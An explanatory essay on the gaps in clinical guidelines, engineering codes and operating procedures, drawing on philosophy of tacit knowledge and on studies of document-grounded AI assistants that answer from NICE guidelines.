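# What Written Professional Protocols Leave Out, and Where AI Assistants That Rely on Them Will Fail

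## Protocols, their readers and assistants that answer from documents

Clinical guidelines, engineering codes and operating procedures are instructions that professionals write mainly for other professionals. They leave out much of what those readers already know, so an untrained reader can follow one exactly and still do something its writers didn't intend.

In an invented case, a sheet on a surgical ward has two instructions: "Record blood pressure every four hours. Call the doctor if the upper figure falls below 90." A patient two days out from a bowel operation has an upper figure of 98. An intelligent outsider, helping for the evening, records it, sees that it is above 90 and plans to come back in four hours. A trained nurse who gets the same reading looks back through the chart and finds that his usual figure is about 150. She also notices that he is pale and restless and that his hands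 are cold. She takes the pressure again, checks the dressing and rings the doctor. Both followed the sheet, but most of what the nurse did was not on it.

The word *protocol* here covers any written professional instruction, such as a guideline, code, checklist or standard operating procedure. A *gap* is something a competent practitioner would know or do that the protocol does not state. The word "competent" excludes what practitioners add out of habit or superstition. *Tacit knowledge* is what a practitioner knows and uses but has not put into words, whether or not she could. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the sociologist Harry Collins later divided it into kinds. Gaps and tacit knowledge only partly overlap. The sheet left out why 98 is low for a man who usually runs at 150, but any nurse could explain it, and nursing textbooks do.

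### Who writes protocols, and for whom

A clinical guideline collects recommendations about a condition or a treatment. The main British publisher is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which says that independent committees consider the evidence and make the recommendations. For cancer, many clinicians use guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. NCCN tries to include on each panel every core specialty involved in the care, plus a patient advocate where it can find one.

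The ASCO Post's *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Launches NCCN Guidelines Navigator* lists physicians, nurses, pharmacists, payers, patients and caregivers as readers of the guidelines. The terms of use on JNCCN 360, a website that carries the network's content, require any clinician who treats a patient by the guidelines to apply independent medical judgment to that patient's circumstances. Patients may therefore read the guidelines, but using them as intended requires medical judgment.

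Engineering codes set requirements for designing, building and inspecting things such as boilers, bridges and wiring. Committees of engineers draft the codes under a professional society or standards body, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for pressure vessels or the European Committee for Standardization for structures. Governments often give the codes legal force. The readers are designers, fabricators and inspectors, and some committees state what training they assume readers have.

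A standard operating procedure is usually a more modest document, written by one organisation for its own staff to set out who does what and in which order. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospitals and departments also write local documents that adapt national guidance to their own workflows and constraints. The acute-care guidelines collected for the paper from one London hospital averaged 746 words. A patient may therefore fall under a national guideline, a hospital guideline and a ward sheet at once, each with a different author and different assumptions about the reader.

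### How an assistant answers from documents

An AI assistant that works from such texts is another kind of reader, and an unusual one, because it was trained on more medical text than a nurse could read in a lifetime but has never taken anyone's blood pressure. A *document-grounded assistant* is an AI system whose developers or users have told it to answer from supplied or retrieved documents. The usual technique is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model before it answers.

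In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind that they built on the NICE guidelines. They downloaded 2,164 NICE documents in July 2025 and kept the 300 full clinical guidelines. These average 9,611 words, about thirteen times the length of the London hospital's documents.

A program then cut the guidelines into passages, mostly at headings. It split pieces longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and merged pieces shorter than 200 with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages. A separate embedding model turned each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar lists.

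When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it to numbers too, and the program ranks every passage by how closely its numbers match. A second ranking counts the words each passage shares with the question and gives rare words more weight, which helps with unusual medical terms. The program then combines the two rankings. Another model reads the top fifteen passages alongside the question and reorders them, and the best ten go on to the next step.

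In one of their examples, the question is whether doctors should consider dissolving a clot through a catheter for someone who has had symptoms of a deep vein thrombosis in the pelvis and thigh for the past month. The matching passage scores 0.95 for similarity, and a passage on hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15. The matching passage recommends considering the treatment for people with symptoms for less than 14 days, good functional status, a life expectancy of a year or more and a low risk of bleeding.

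Finally, the program puts the question and the retrieved passages into one prompt, with standing instructions to use only the information in the passages and to reply that it found no relevant NICE guideline if the passages don't address the question. The model then writes the answer. In the clot example, it has the easy task of working out that a month is longer than 14 days. A doctor with a patient at day ten has a harder job, because the passage leaves her to judge what counts as good functional status and a low risk of bleeding.

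In tests on 7,901 questions, the system ranked the right passage first 81% of the time and among the first ten 99.1% of the time. On seventy further questions, the researchers measured faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the guideline text supports. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34.8% from memory and 99.5% with retrieval, and GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% and 99.3%. A true claim lowers the score if the guideline text doesn't support it, so o4-mini's 34.8% doesn't mean that two-thirds of its claims were false. Seven clinicians from the National Health Service then marked the answers produced with retrieval. They gave GPT-4.1 98.7% for accuracy, and on average each judged one of its seventy answers unsafe, compared with three for o4-mini.

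Most of those unsafe answers were incomplete, for example giving only some of the criteria for cancer screening, and contained nothing made up. The faithfulness score cannot detect omissions because it checks only what is in an answer. A language model wrote the 7,901 retrieval questions from the passages themselves, and each of the seventy questions had its answer inside a single guideline. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether the system declines to answer when NICE has no suitable guidance. The results are strong evidence that such an assistant can find and repeat what a guideline contains, but they provide almost no evidence about how it handles gaps, because no question required anything that the guidelines leave out.

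Other systems work differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a teaching example with only fifteen diabetes recommendations, in which the program searches using the patient's current state instead of a typed question. Some newer systems let the model search again when it rates the first passages as insufficient. On 1 December 2026, NCCN (2026) added an AI chat to its cancer guidelines, which by its own description answers only from their content. Every user, including the outsider from the ward, gets two free sessions a month, and health care providers with a registered number get more.

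### What the model brings with it

Every assistant that answers from documents also relies on what its model learned in training. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) describes RAG systems as able to combine retrieved documents with "parametric knowledge", the information that training has stored in the model's weights. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of these systems, writes the probability that a model by itself gives answer *y* to question *x* as P(*y* | *x*). That probability comes entirely from training. Retrieval changes it to P(*y* | *x*, *d*), where *d* is the retrieved passage, but the same trained model still computes it.

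The training text includes protocols as well as textbooks, case reports, encyclopedias and forum arguments. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes a collection for training medical models that holds 46,000 clinical guidelines, five million full papers and the abstracts of 16.1 million more. In one collection for general-purpose models, about 17% of the text came from PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. A model's training text may therefore include the guideline it is answering from, possibly in an older edition.

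*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) examined where models could have learned the shorthand that clinicians use in their notes. For a typical abbreviation, about a third of the relevant web pages were research papers, 5% were medical encyclopedias or dictionaries, and about 2% each came from clinician forums and patient forums. The mix varies a lot between terms, and patient forums accounted for 61% of the pages on "Abx" (antibiotics).

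Some of the language used on hospital wards rarely appears on the web. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in a set of discharge notes from one hospital. Jia and colleagues estimated that 12 documents in one large training collection explain it, and found none in two others. Every model they tested on it failed except the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 96% of all their shorthand questions correctly. Better models do pick up rare terms, but the text they learn from is a poor sample of what people write at work and is presumably even less representative of what they say.

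Developers can tell a model to use only the passages, as Lewis and colleagues did, but models vary in how well they comply. Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a small model that instruction with three true but off-topic passages, and the model declined to answer all 147 times. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly. Earlier studies found that models drew on their own knowledge much more despite such limits. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) found that base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, often gave correct answers that were in none of the supplied documents, even though they had been told to decline in such cases. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that that year's leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient.

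Assistants that keep strictly to their documents can also fail. When Thakur and colleagues used a prompt that allowed only the supplied passages, models declined to answer many questions they should have been able to answer. Suppose the outsider on the ward asks an assistant about the 98. Under a strict instruction, it can report that 98 is above the sheet's threshold, which is true but doesn't help the patient. Under a looser one, it may add that a drop from 150 matters, but then the outsider can't easily tell which sentence came from the sheet and which from the model's imperfect recall of its training data.

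Even the strictest design depends on what the model learned in training. In one method that Ive and colleagues tested, the model may only output line numbers, and an ordinary program prints those lines of the guideline word for word. The answer can't contain invented text, but the model still needs medical knowledge to choose the lines well. Results from another of their methods suggest that this knowledge helps. The model first drafts an answer from memory, and a second step looks for guideline sentences that support or correct the draft. On full-length NICE guidelines, this method recovered more of the medical terms in the reference answers than any rival method, with all three models they tried.

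### Four reasons why something is missing

The nurse's extra steps were missing from the ward sheet for different reasons, which call for different remedies. This reference distinguishes four. The classification is its own, and others may also be sensible.

Some things are hard to put into words. A nurse could write "pale, restless, cold hands", but a beginner reading this would still not know how pale is too pale, or how this restlessness differs from that of a patient who wants to go home.

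Other things go unwritten because everyone takes them for granted. Nurses learn early that a fall from 150 to 98 matters, so whoever wrote the sheet had no reason to repeat it. Leaving such things out is often good writing. Clinicians short of time already struggle to find what they need in guidelines of nearly ten thousand words. A guideline that spelled out everything a competent reader knows would be many times longer and would be used even less.

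Protocols also leave out facts that are true only in one place. Suppose pagers don't work in one hospital corridor, so the night doctor carries a phone whose number is on a sticky note by the desk. A national committee cannot know that. The hospital's own guideline could include it, but it would go out of date with the next change of rota.

People also prefer not to write some things down. Suppose one consultant is slow to answer at night, so the experienced nurses ring the intensive care team first. Everybody on the ward knows this, but no manager would sign a procedure that included it. Organisations may also leave a practice out because they fear lawsuits, or because it is a shortcut they tolerate but would not defend in public.

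A gap may have several of these reasons behind it. The slow consultant, for example, is both a local matter and an embarrassing one. The reasons can also change over time. If someone produces a good set of photographs of pale patients, part of what was hard to put into words can now be recorded, even if no one has yet added it to the protocol. Reasons overlap in engineering too. An inspector may feel that a weld looks wrong but be unable to describe what she sees, and she may also leave it out of her report because she has no measurement to support it.

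## Whether expert knowledge can be written down

A longer inspection code would help an AI assistant that answers from it only if someone could put into words what the weld inspector sees. If someone could, the code omits it because writing it down takes effort and money. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have argued about this since the 1940s, often while meaning different things by "you can't write it down." It can mean that the expert can't say what she knows, or that nobody could, even a researcher who studied her with instruments. It can also mean that people can say it, but a reader who memorizes the words still can't do the job.

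### Polanyi: attending from the parts to the whole

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the slogan that we can know more than we can tell. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, built his case on perception. A person who recognises a friend in a crowd attends to the face as a whole. She relies on the eyes, the mouth and the way they sit together, but she isn't attending to any of them, and she usually couldn't explain how she knew. Polanyi described this as attending *from* the particulars *to* the whole. He called her awareness of the particulars *subsidiary* and her awareness of the face *focal*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

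1. Skilled recognition and skilled action combine many particulars into a whole.
2. While this happens, the expert attends to the whole and has only subsidiary awareness of the particulars.
3. Subsidiary awareness of a thing may not be enough to identify it.
4. So the expert may be unable to say which particulars she relied on, or how she combined them.

Some particulars, such as the contractions of the eye muscles, never reach awareness. Others can be attended to, but doing so disrupts the performance, as when a pianist starts to think about his fingers and seizes up. In a physics journal in 1962, Polanyi had already attributed this to a loss of meaning, in which a person who focuses entirely on one particular loses sight of what it contributes to the whole.

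His experimental evidence came from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they couldn't pick them out when asked. The experimenters knew which syllables preceded the shocks, so the result supports the claim that a person can know something she can't tell, but not the claim that nobody could tell it.

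Polanyi did make the stronger claim that some knowledge cannot be conveyed in words or pictures. He thought students gain such knowledge in practical classes on identifying diseases, rocks and plants, and he pointed to medical students, who struggle for weeks to make out the shapes in a lung X-ray. But their struggle shows only that students need practice as well as explanation. A radiologist may still be able to say a good deal about what she is looking for.

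His bicycle example has the same limit. Polanyi explained that a cyclist corrects a lean by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean, r ∝ v²/a. Nobody learns to ride from this formula, but Polanyi was able to write it down.

Polanyi also argued that explicit knowledge always depends on tacit knowledge. Someone who has memorised a driving manual without ever seeing a car must still work out which pedal is which and what pressing it feels like before the text can guide him. Polanyi concluded that wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable".

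### Why no protocol applies itself

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had reached a similar conclusion twenty years earlier with a different argument. *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) argues against the view that acting intelligently means considering some truths and then acting on them. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim she can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but he still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to use it.

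Ryle borrowed a second example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows, so the teacher adds another premise, and so on forever. The pupil lacks the ability to reason, and adding premises can't give it to him.

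Applied to a protocol, the argument goes like this:

1. Somebody has to apply an instruction to the case in front of her.
2. She can do this well or badly, so it takes judgement.
3. Suppose that this judgement consisted entirely in knowing a further instruction, which explained how to apply the original one.
4. She would have to apply the further instruction as well, and could do that well or badly too.
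5. She would then need yet another instruction, without end, and could never begin.
6. But people do begin. So at some point somebody applies an instruction using judgement that is not itself one more instruction.

An outsider following the ward sheet has to call the doctor if the patient's upper blood pressure figure falls below 90. A careful manager might add "or if it is much lower than usual for this patient". The outsider then has to decide what is usual and how large a drop counts as "much lower". The manager can define "usual" as the average of the last six readings, but someone still has to notice if two of them were taken with a cuff of the wrong size.

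Ludwig Wittgenstein took this argument further in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learnt to continue a series by adding two reaches 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. He insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule another way, but the pupil can misinterpret that explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule can't always mean interpreting it, and that people ultimately follow rules because they have been trained to do so within a shared practice.

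This shows that every set of instructions leaves out some of the judgement needed to apply it. It does not show that any particular piece of knowledge cannot be written down, although people often treat it as if it did. Nor does it show that every set must leave out the same judgement, just as every number has a larger number but no number is larger than all of them. The manager did write down each thing the outsider was missing, but there was always more to add.

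Ryle himself allowed that we can always, in principle, state why a skilled person succeeds. He thought such statements belonged in "manuals for novices" and were no use to people who already had the skill. That goes too far. Airline pilots know every item on their checklists but still use them, because they can forget a step they know.

### Collins: three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thought Polanyi had made tacit knowledge needlessly mysterious, as a passage quoted in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (Kiesling, 2010) shows. In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins classified tacit knowledge by what keeps people from putting it into words.

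*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because of how they deal with each other or how their work is organised. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle, which a cyclist can't explain but a scientist could in principle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the sense of what is acceptable to say in a language, and Collins thought nobody yet knew how to make it explicit. He counted riding a bicycle through traffic as collective because it depends on what drivers in a particular country expect of each other.

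Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, had earlier listed five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on when they visit each other's laboratories. Four of them correspond roughly to the relational kind, and they explain why sayable things go unsaid:

- *Concealed* knowledge: the expert wants to keep the tricks of the trade, or the journal has no room for them.
- *Mismatched salience*: the expert doesn't realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
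- *Ostensive* knowledge: pointing to the thing conveys what words, diagrams and photographs don't.
- *Unrecognised* knowledge: the expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters, and the learner picks up the habit.

The fifth kind, which Collins called *uncognizable*, covers abilities such as forming acceptable sentences in one's native language. He thought people could acquire these only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models are an awkward case for that view because they form acceptable sentences after training on huge amounts of text, although no author of that text had set out the rules the models follow. Text can evidently convey some abilities even when it doesn't state the rules behind them.

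Collins developed these ideas by studying physicists trying to copy each other's work. His first study, published in 1974, followed laboratories that wanted to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser, after another laboratory had published the design. He found that none of them managed it from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a laser working. A physicist he later quoted said that another type, the helium-neon laser, took so much patience to line up that anyone who didn't already know it could work would have given up.

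The sapphire study is much more detailed. The *quality factor*, or Q, of a sapphire crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷. Some in the West began to doubt the Russian figures.

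In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague, whom Collins called Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. They still didn't get a high Q. The Glasgow team spent three weeks trying twenty different ways of hanging a crystal that Checkhov had left behind, but reached only 2 × 10⁷. Checkhov then looked in his notebooks and found that the crystal was a poor one. He came back with another in June 1999, and after about 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q of over 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

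The crystal had to hang so that almost no energy leaked into the thread or the clamp. A book published by the Moscow group said it was important to have a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal, but it didn't give the amount. The Glasgow physicists said they couldn't put the amount into words either. They judged it from the band of grease left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, but only some people had the right skin for this.

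The book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a rough sketch. The Glasgow group had been using longer threads, and steel piano wire instead of fine silk. They had spent two and a half hours pumping out the air before each run, when half that time would do for all but the final measurements. Their leader said the most important thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a low value after a morning of identical results, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

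According to Commoncog, a website about business expertise, Collins concluded that if physicists can't convey all this in detailed published specifications, other fields should expect to do no better. That seems too pessimistic, because the physicists were working at the edge of what anyone could do, while nurses take blood pressure millions of times a day. Collins also noted that an Australian group had briefly reported reproducing the Russian result independently in July 1999, so a visit from Checkhov may not have been necessary.

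The study also does not show that any of this knowledge was beyond words. Collins found no uncognizable knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, and his own paper describes the silk, the short thread, the lard and the ear. He even suggested a simple way to convey how much patience the work required. Researchers could report how many months and failed runs a result had first taken them, and how many it still took. That leaves only the feel for the right amount of grease.

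*Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins's scheme confuses knowing how to do something with the physical process that a scientist could explain, and traces the confusion to a misreading of Wittgenstein on rules. A complete physical account of balancing on a bicycle would describe what the cyclist's body does, but it isn't obvious that it would put what she knows into words.

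### Is knowing how just knowing facts?

Ryle's view that knowing how differs from knowing facts was the standard one until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged it in 2001. Their main argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains it, starts from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means that Mary knows a fact that answers the question "Where can she find one?" "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers the question "How could she swim?" In general, a person knows how to do something if there is some way that she knows is a way for her to do it. Stanley's *Know How* (2011) held that knowing how consists entirely of this knowledge of facts.

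They also answered the regress, which works against this theory only if people have to contemplate a piece of knowledge before using it. People leave a room by turning the doorknob without ever saying to themselves that turning it opens the door. This answer may well save the theory, but it doesn't support the idea of a self-sufficient protocol, because in giving it they concede that people apply what they know without consulting anything further.

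The obvious objection is that knowing facts doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a fact of the right kind but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson replied that she must know the fact under a *practical mode of presentation*, meaning that she must think of that way of swimming as a swimmer does. Critics found this obscure, or suspected that it reintroduced know-how under another name. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) thought they had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. Rusu (2025) was still working on the problem twenty years later in *Practical Modes of Presentation*.

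The outcome of this debate matters less to someone writing a protocol than one might expect. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that what the swimmer knows is a fact, writing down that fact doesn't convey the swimmer's practical way of thinking of it.

A later and more useful defence, by the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, compares a practical way of thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the machine can already carry out. By analogy, "check the dressing" is a complete instruction for a nurse, who can already do it. The outsider would need it broken into several smaller instructions, and no breakdown would be fine enough for an assistant with no hands or eyes.

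### The price of writing things down

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) were sceptical about tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, and thought their colleagues were applying the term to knowledge that was merely unwritten. Kimble describes their scheme in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. It divides knowledge into what people have already articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what nobody could articulate. The three economists set the last group aside as "not very interesting" and concentrated on the middle one.

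Part of that middle group has in fact been written down. People who work together may have what Cowan and colleagues call a *codebook*, an agreed text that fixes what things mean, and know it so well that nobody opens it. A visitor sees them acting without instructions and concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues believed that many of the studies showing the importance of tacit knowledge had made this mistake. The nurse's reaction to 98 is a good example, since her textbook explains it but she hasn't looked at that page for years.

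They argued that where no codebook exists, the decision to write one depends on its perceived costs and benefits. People have to agree on terms, settle disputes, draft the text, and keep it consistent as the work changes. This effort is most worthwhile where the facts are stable and many people will use them, and least worthwhile where everything depends on relationships that keep shifting.

This explains a good deal of what protocols leave out, but the economists reached such a neat answer partly by setting aside the hard cases. The historian Paul Duguid revived the regress argument against them. A codebook needs a reader who can interpret it, and a second codebook written to explain the first would need interpreting too. Writing knowledge down can also do harm. Kimble cites Xerox, whose early attempts to record its employees' knowledge captured how the company thought they worked and missed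 what they actually did, which later proved vital.

In 2014, the labour economist David Autor drew a different conclusion, which he called *Polanyi's paradox*. A conventional program needs a rule for every step, so a task is hard to automate if the people who do it can't state their rules. Autor used this to explain why computers had replaced so many clerks and machine operators but fewer managers or cleaners, whose work takes judgement or adaptability.

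Machine learning loosened that constraint, because a system can learn from examples without anyone stating the rule. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of games and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. So a machine may still be able to learn what experts can't put into words, provided that the examples contain it. The record of a Go game includes every move, but a nurse may write "looks unwell" in her notes and leave out everything that made her think so.

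### Three cases

*Riding a bicycle* is the case that suits Polanyi best. The physics fits on a page, but reading it doesn't help anyone stay on. Stanley and Williamson can say that the cyclist knows a fact, but even on their view she has to practise. On Collins's account, the obstacle is the human body, because a rider can't calculate the radius of a turn in time to keep her balance. A robot might use the formula directly, so even here the limit is in the reader rather than in what words can express. Most of what protocols leave out isn't like this, although putting a needle into a vein or setting a clamp comes close.

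*Recognising a sick child* is harder to classify. An experienced nurse may look at a feverish two-year-old and know at once that something is wrong, which fits Polanyi's account of faces. But she can usually name some of what she noticed, such as mottled skin, a weak cry or a child who doesn't object to the examination. Video can show a beginner more than a list can. Researchers can also compare children who turned out to be seriously ill with those who didn't, and find signs the nurse used without knowing it. In Collins's terms, much of her knowledge is ostensive or unrecognised, and both kinds shrink as people study them.

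Some expert knowledge may be impossible to write down. To judge whether a child's signs are "weak" or "mottled", a reader must have seen many healthy children, and a further definition would rely on the same experience. Whether a nurse's overall impression is better than a written score is a separate question that needs evidence about outcomes, because an impression that can't be put into words can still be wrong.

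*Knowing whom to telephone at night* is philosophically the easy case, because a name and a number can easily be written down. But the rota changes, and keeping a written list current takes effort, which is the kind of obstacle the economists would expect. The staff's silence about the slow consultant is concealed knowledge in Collins's sense. He would add that it may not occur to anyone that a newcomer doesn't know.

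But knowing whom to ring is hard to separate from knowing whether a problem is worth waking someone for, and how to describe it so that he comes. Those judgments depend on what doctors and nurses in that hospital expect of each other, which Collins counts as collective knowledge. The regress applies too, because a rule such as "ring again if he doesn't come promptly" leaves the nurse to decide what counts as promptly for this patient.

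### How much text could supply

Polanyi's position leaves the least room for writing expert knowledge down. He holds that text can give facts and directions to readers who already have the trained perception to use them, but can't give readers that perception. Ryle and Wittgenstein allow that a writer could add any particular item to a protocol, but not that a writer could add them all. On their view, a longer protocol can be better, but it will always need a competent reader.

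For Collins, whether knowledge can be written down depends on its kind. Writers could supply any given piece of relational knowledge if they knew who lacked it, though never all of it at once. They could describe somatic knowledge without passing on the skill, and so far they can't spell out collective knowledge. Stanley and Williamson's theory implies that everything an expert knows how to do corresponds to some fact, but how much a written fact helps depends on what the reader can already do. For Cowan and colleagues, how much knowledge people write down depends mostly on cost. The amount should grow if writing, updating or searching text becomes cheaper, so methods of getting experts to say what they know matter in practice.

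These positions differ most on the bicycle and the sick child. None of them gives a reason why the ward sheet couldn't have included an instruction for the outsider to compare each reading with the patient's usual one.

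## The competence that guidelines and codes assume

The ward sheet's author probably left out that comparison because every nurse she was writing for would make it anyway. *Assumed competence* is the training, skill and care that a protocol's writers take for granted in its reader. They usually leave the assumption unstated, but the committees behind some major codes and guidelines have written it down, and they openly admit that their documents are incomplete.

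### What the drafters expect

EN 1990 is the European standard that lays the basis for designing buildings and bridges. The 2023 edition has a clause 1.2 with the heading "Assumptions", which UNI, the Italian standards body, reproduces from the final draft. The drafters first assume that the designer uses reasonable skill and care, appropriate to the circumstances, and draws on the knowledge and good practice generally available at the time. They also assume that the people who make the design have appropriate qualifications and experience. The rest of the clause covers what happens outside the design office:

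- The builders have appropriate skill and experience.
- Somebody adequately controls and supervises the work, both in design and on site.
- The builders use materials and products as the relevant standards and the project's specifications require.
- The owner maintains the structure adequately.
- People use the structure in the way the designer assumed.

Much of the competence that a code assumes is that of people who may never open it. Suppose an engineer designs a steel balcony and every calculation is correct. If nobody repaints it for thirty years and a third of the steel rusts away, those calculations no longer apply. The code's partial factors, which add a safety margin to loads and strengths, aren't meant to cover that much neglect.

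The clause doesn't define "reasonable", "appropriate" or "adequate". For help meeting the assumptions, the drafters refer readers to an annex on managing design and construction. In CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), an earlier draft of the same standard, this annex is non-binding guidance, with sections on checking designs and inspecting the work. An owner can find out more easily whether a second engineer checked the calculations than whether the first one was careful. The 2020 draft also lists software developers among its intended users, alongside designers, builders and educators. The assumption about qualified people still applies when software applies the design rules.

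ASME's *Rules for Construction of Power Boilers* (2023), the code that American boiler makers work to, carries a similar warning. In the foreword, the committee writes that the code does not address every aspect of construction, is not a handbook and "cannot replace education, experience, and the use of engineering judgment". By engineering judgment it means the technical judgments of knowledgeable engineers experienced in applying the code. These engineers may do things that the code doesn't mention, but they may never use their judgment to overrule a mandatory requirement.

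The committee names one large gap in the rules, which, with a few exceptions, don't reflect how a particular fluid or a harsh environment will make a vessel deteriorate. The committee allows some margin for deterioration in general, but an engineer whose vessel will hold something corrosive has to know to look further. She is also responsible for every technical assumption in the computer programs she uses, and those programs would presumably include an AI assistant. All this appears only in the foreword, which, according to a footnote, is not part of the official standard.

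NICE puts a statement about professional responsibility at the front of its guidelines. It expects professionals to take the guideline fully into account, together with the needs, preferences and values of the person they are treating. Applying the recommendations isn't mandatory, and the guideline doesn't override the professional's responsibility to make decisions that suit the individual. A doctor may therefore depart from a NICE recommendation for a good reason, whereas an engineer may only fill in where the ASME rules are silent. (How much legal weight a guideline carries is another matter.)

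These statements probably do protect the publishers legally, but they are also true, and in the European code at least, the design rules depend on them. Their weakness is that they are so general. An outsider who reads "appropriately qualified and experienced" can learn that the code wasn't written for him, but not what he will get wrong.

Someone who asks an assistant may never see a guideline's paragraph about professional responsibility. The system that Lewis and colleagues built on the NICE guidelines retrieves the ten passages that best match the question. A question about a blood clot is unlikely to match that paragraph, so the model would usually get the recommendation without it. Developers could easily fix this by putting the paragraph in the model's standing instructions, but that wouldn't supply the knowledge that the guidelines assume.

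People who turn guidelines into software find out what is missing sooner than most, because a computer can't run a rule that relies on the reader's common sense. In *Expertise Is What We Want*, Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025) describe a system that Color Health built to work out which tests a new cancer patient still needs. They complain that guidelines "implicitly embed assumptions about domain knowledge" and contain contradictions, ambiguities and gaps. They had OpenAI's o1 model translate each guideline into formal logic, then asked experts to review the translation and resolve the problems it exposed. They had a reason to make the problem sound serious, since they were describing their own product, but their complaint fits what NICE and ASME say about their own documents.

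### How obvious advice stays out of guidelines

Some omissions are deliberate. Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), a method in which they rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and then make a strong or conditional recommendation. The method works badly for advice so obviously right that nobody has tested it, such as wearing a parachute when jumping out of a plane.

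One panel recommended monitoring patients with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited hormone disorder that doctors treat with steroids, for signs of too much steroid. No study has ever compared monitoring with not monitoring, so a panel that applies GRADE mechanically will rate the evidence as low or very low certainty and still make a strong recommendation. The Endocrine Society had made 121 strong recommendations on low or very low certainty evidence, and reviewers judged that 43 of them were obvious advice of this kind, as were 29 of 160 from the World Health Organization (WHO).

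Guyatt, Schünemann and colleagues (2015) argued in *Guideline panels should not GRADE good practice statements* that the evidence in such cases is strong, but indirect and scattered. Doctors know that excess steroid harms patients, that it has recognisable signs and that they can do something about it. A panel could collect and link the studies behind each of these points, but it would be wasting its time. Guyatt and colleagues proposed that panels issue the advice without a grade, as a *good practice statement*.

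The proposal caused controversy when it came before the GRADE Working Group, which maintains the method. The members' main worry was that panels would use ungraded statements to push through strong advice that they hadn't justified. Some thought it unwise to give any guidance on such statements at all. The official version has a noticeably cooler title. Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2016), in *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements*, set five conditions:

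1. The statement is clear, and the reader can act on it.
2. The message is really necessary "in regard to actual health care practice".
3. Acting on it will do far more good than harm, once the panel has considered all the consequences.
4. Collecting and summarising the evidence would be a poor use of the panel's time.
5. The panel has documented an explicit rationale that connects the indirect evidence.

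The second condition is the main one that keeps obvious advice out of guidelines. In the 2015 list, it required only that the message be necessary, and the reference to actual practice came a year later. Guyatt and colleagues explain that a message is necessary if clinicians might otherwise fail to act, and that the best justification is knowing that the guideline's intended readers are failing to do so. They doubt that specialists in congenital adrenal hyperplasia would ever forget to look for excess steroid. If these specialists wouldn't forget, the panel shouldn't include that advice, even though it is one of the paper's leading examples.

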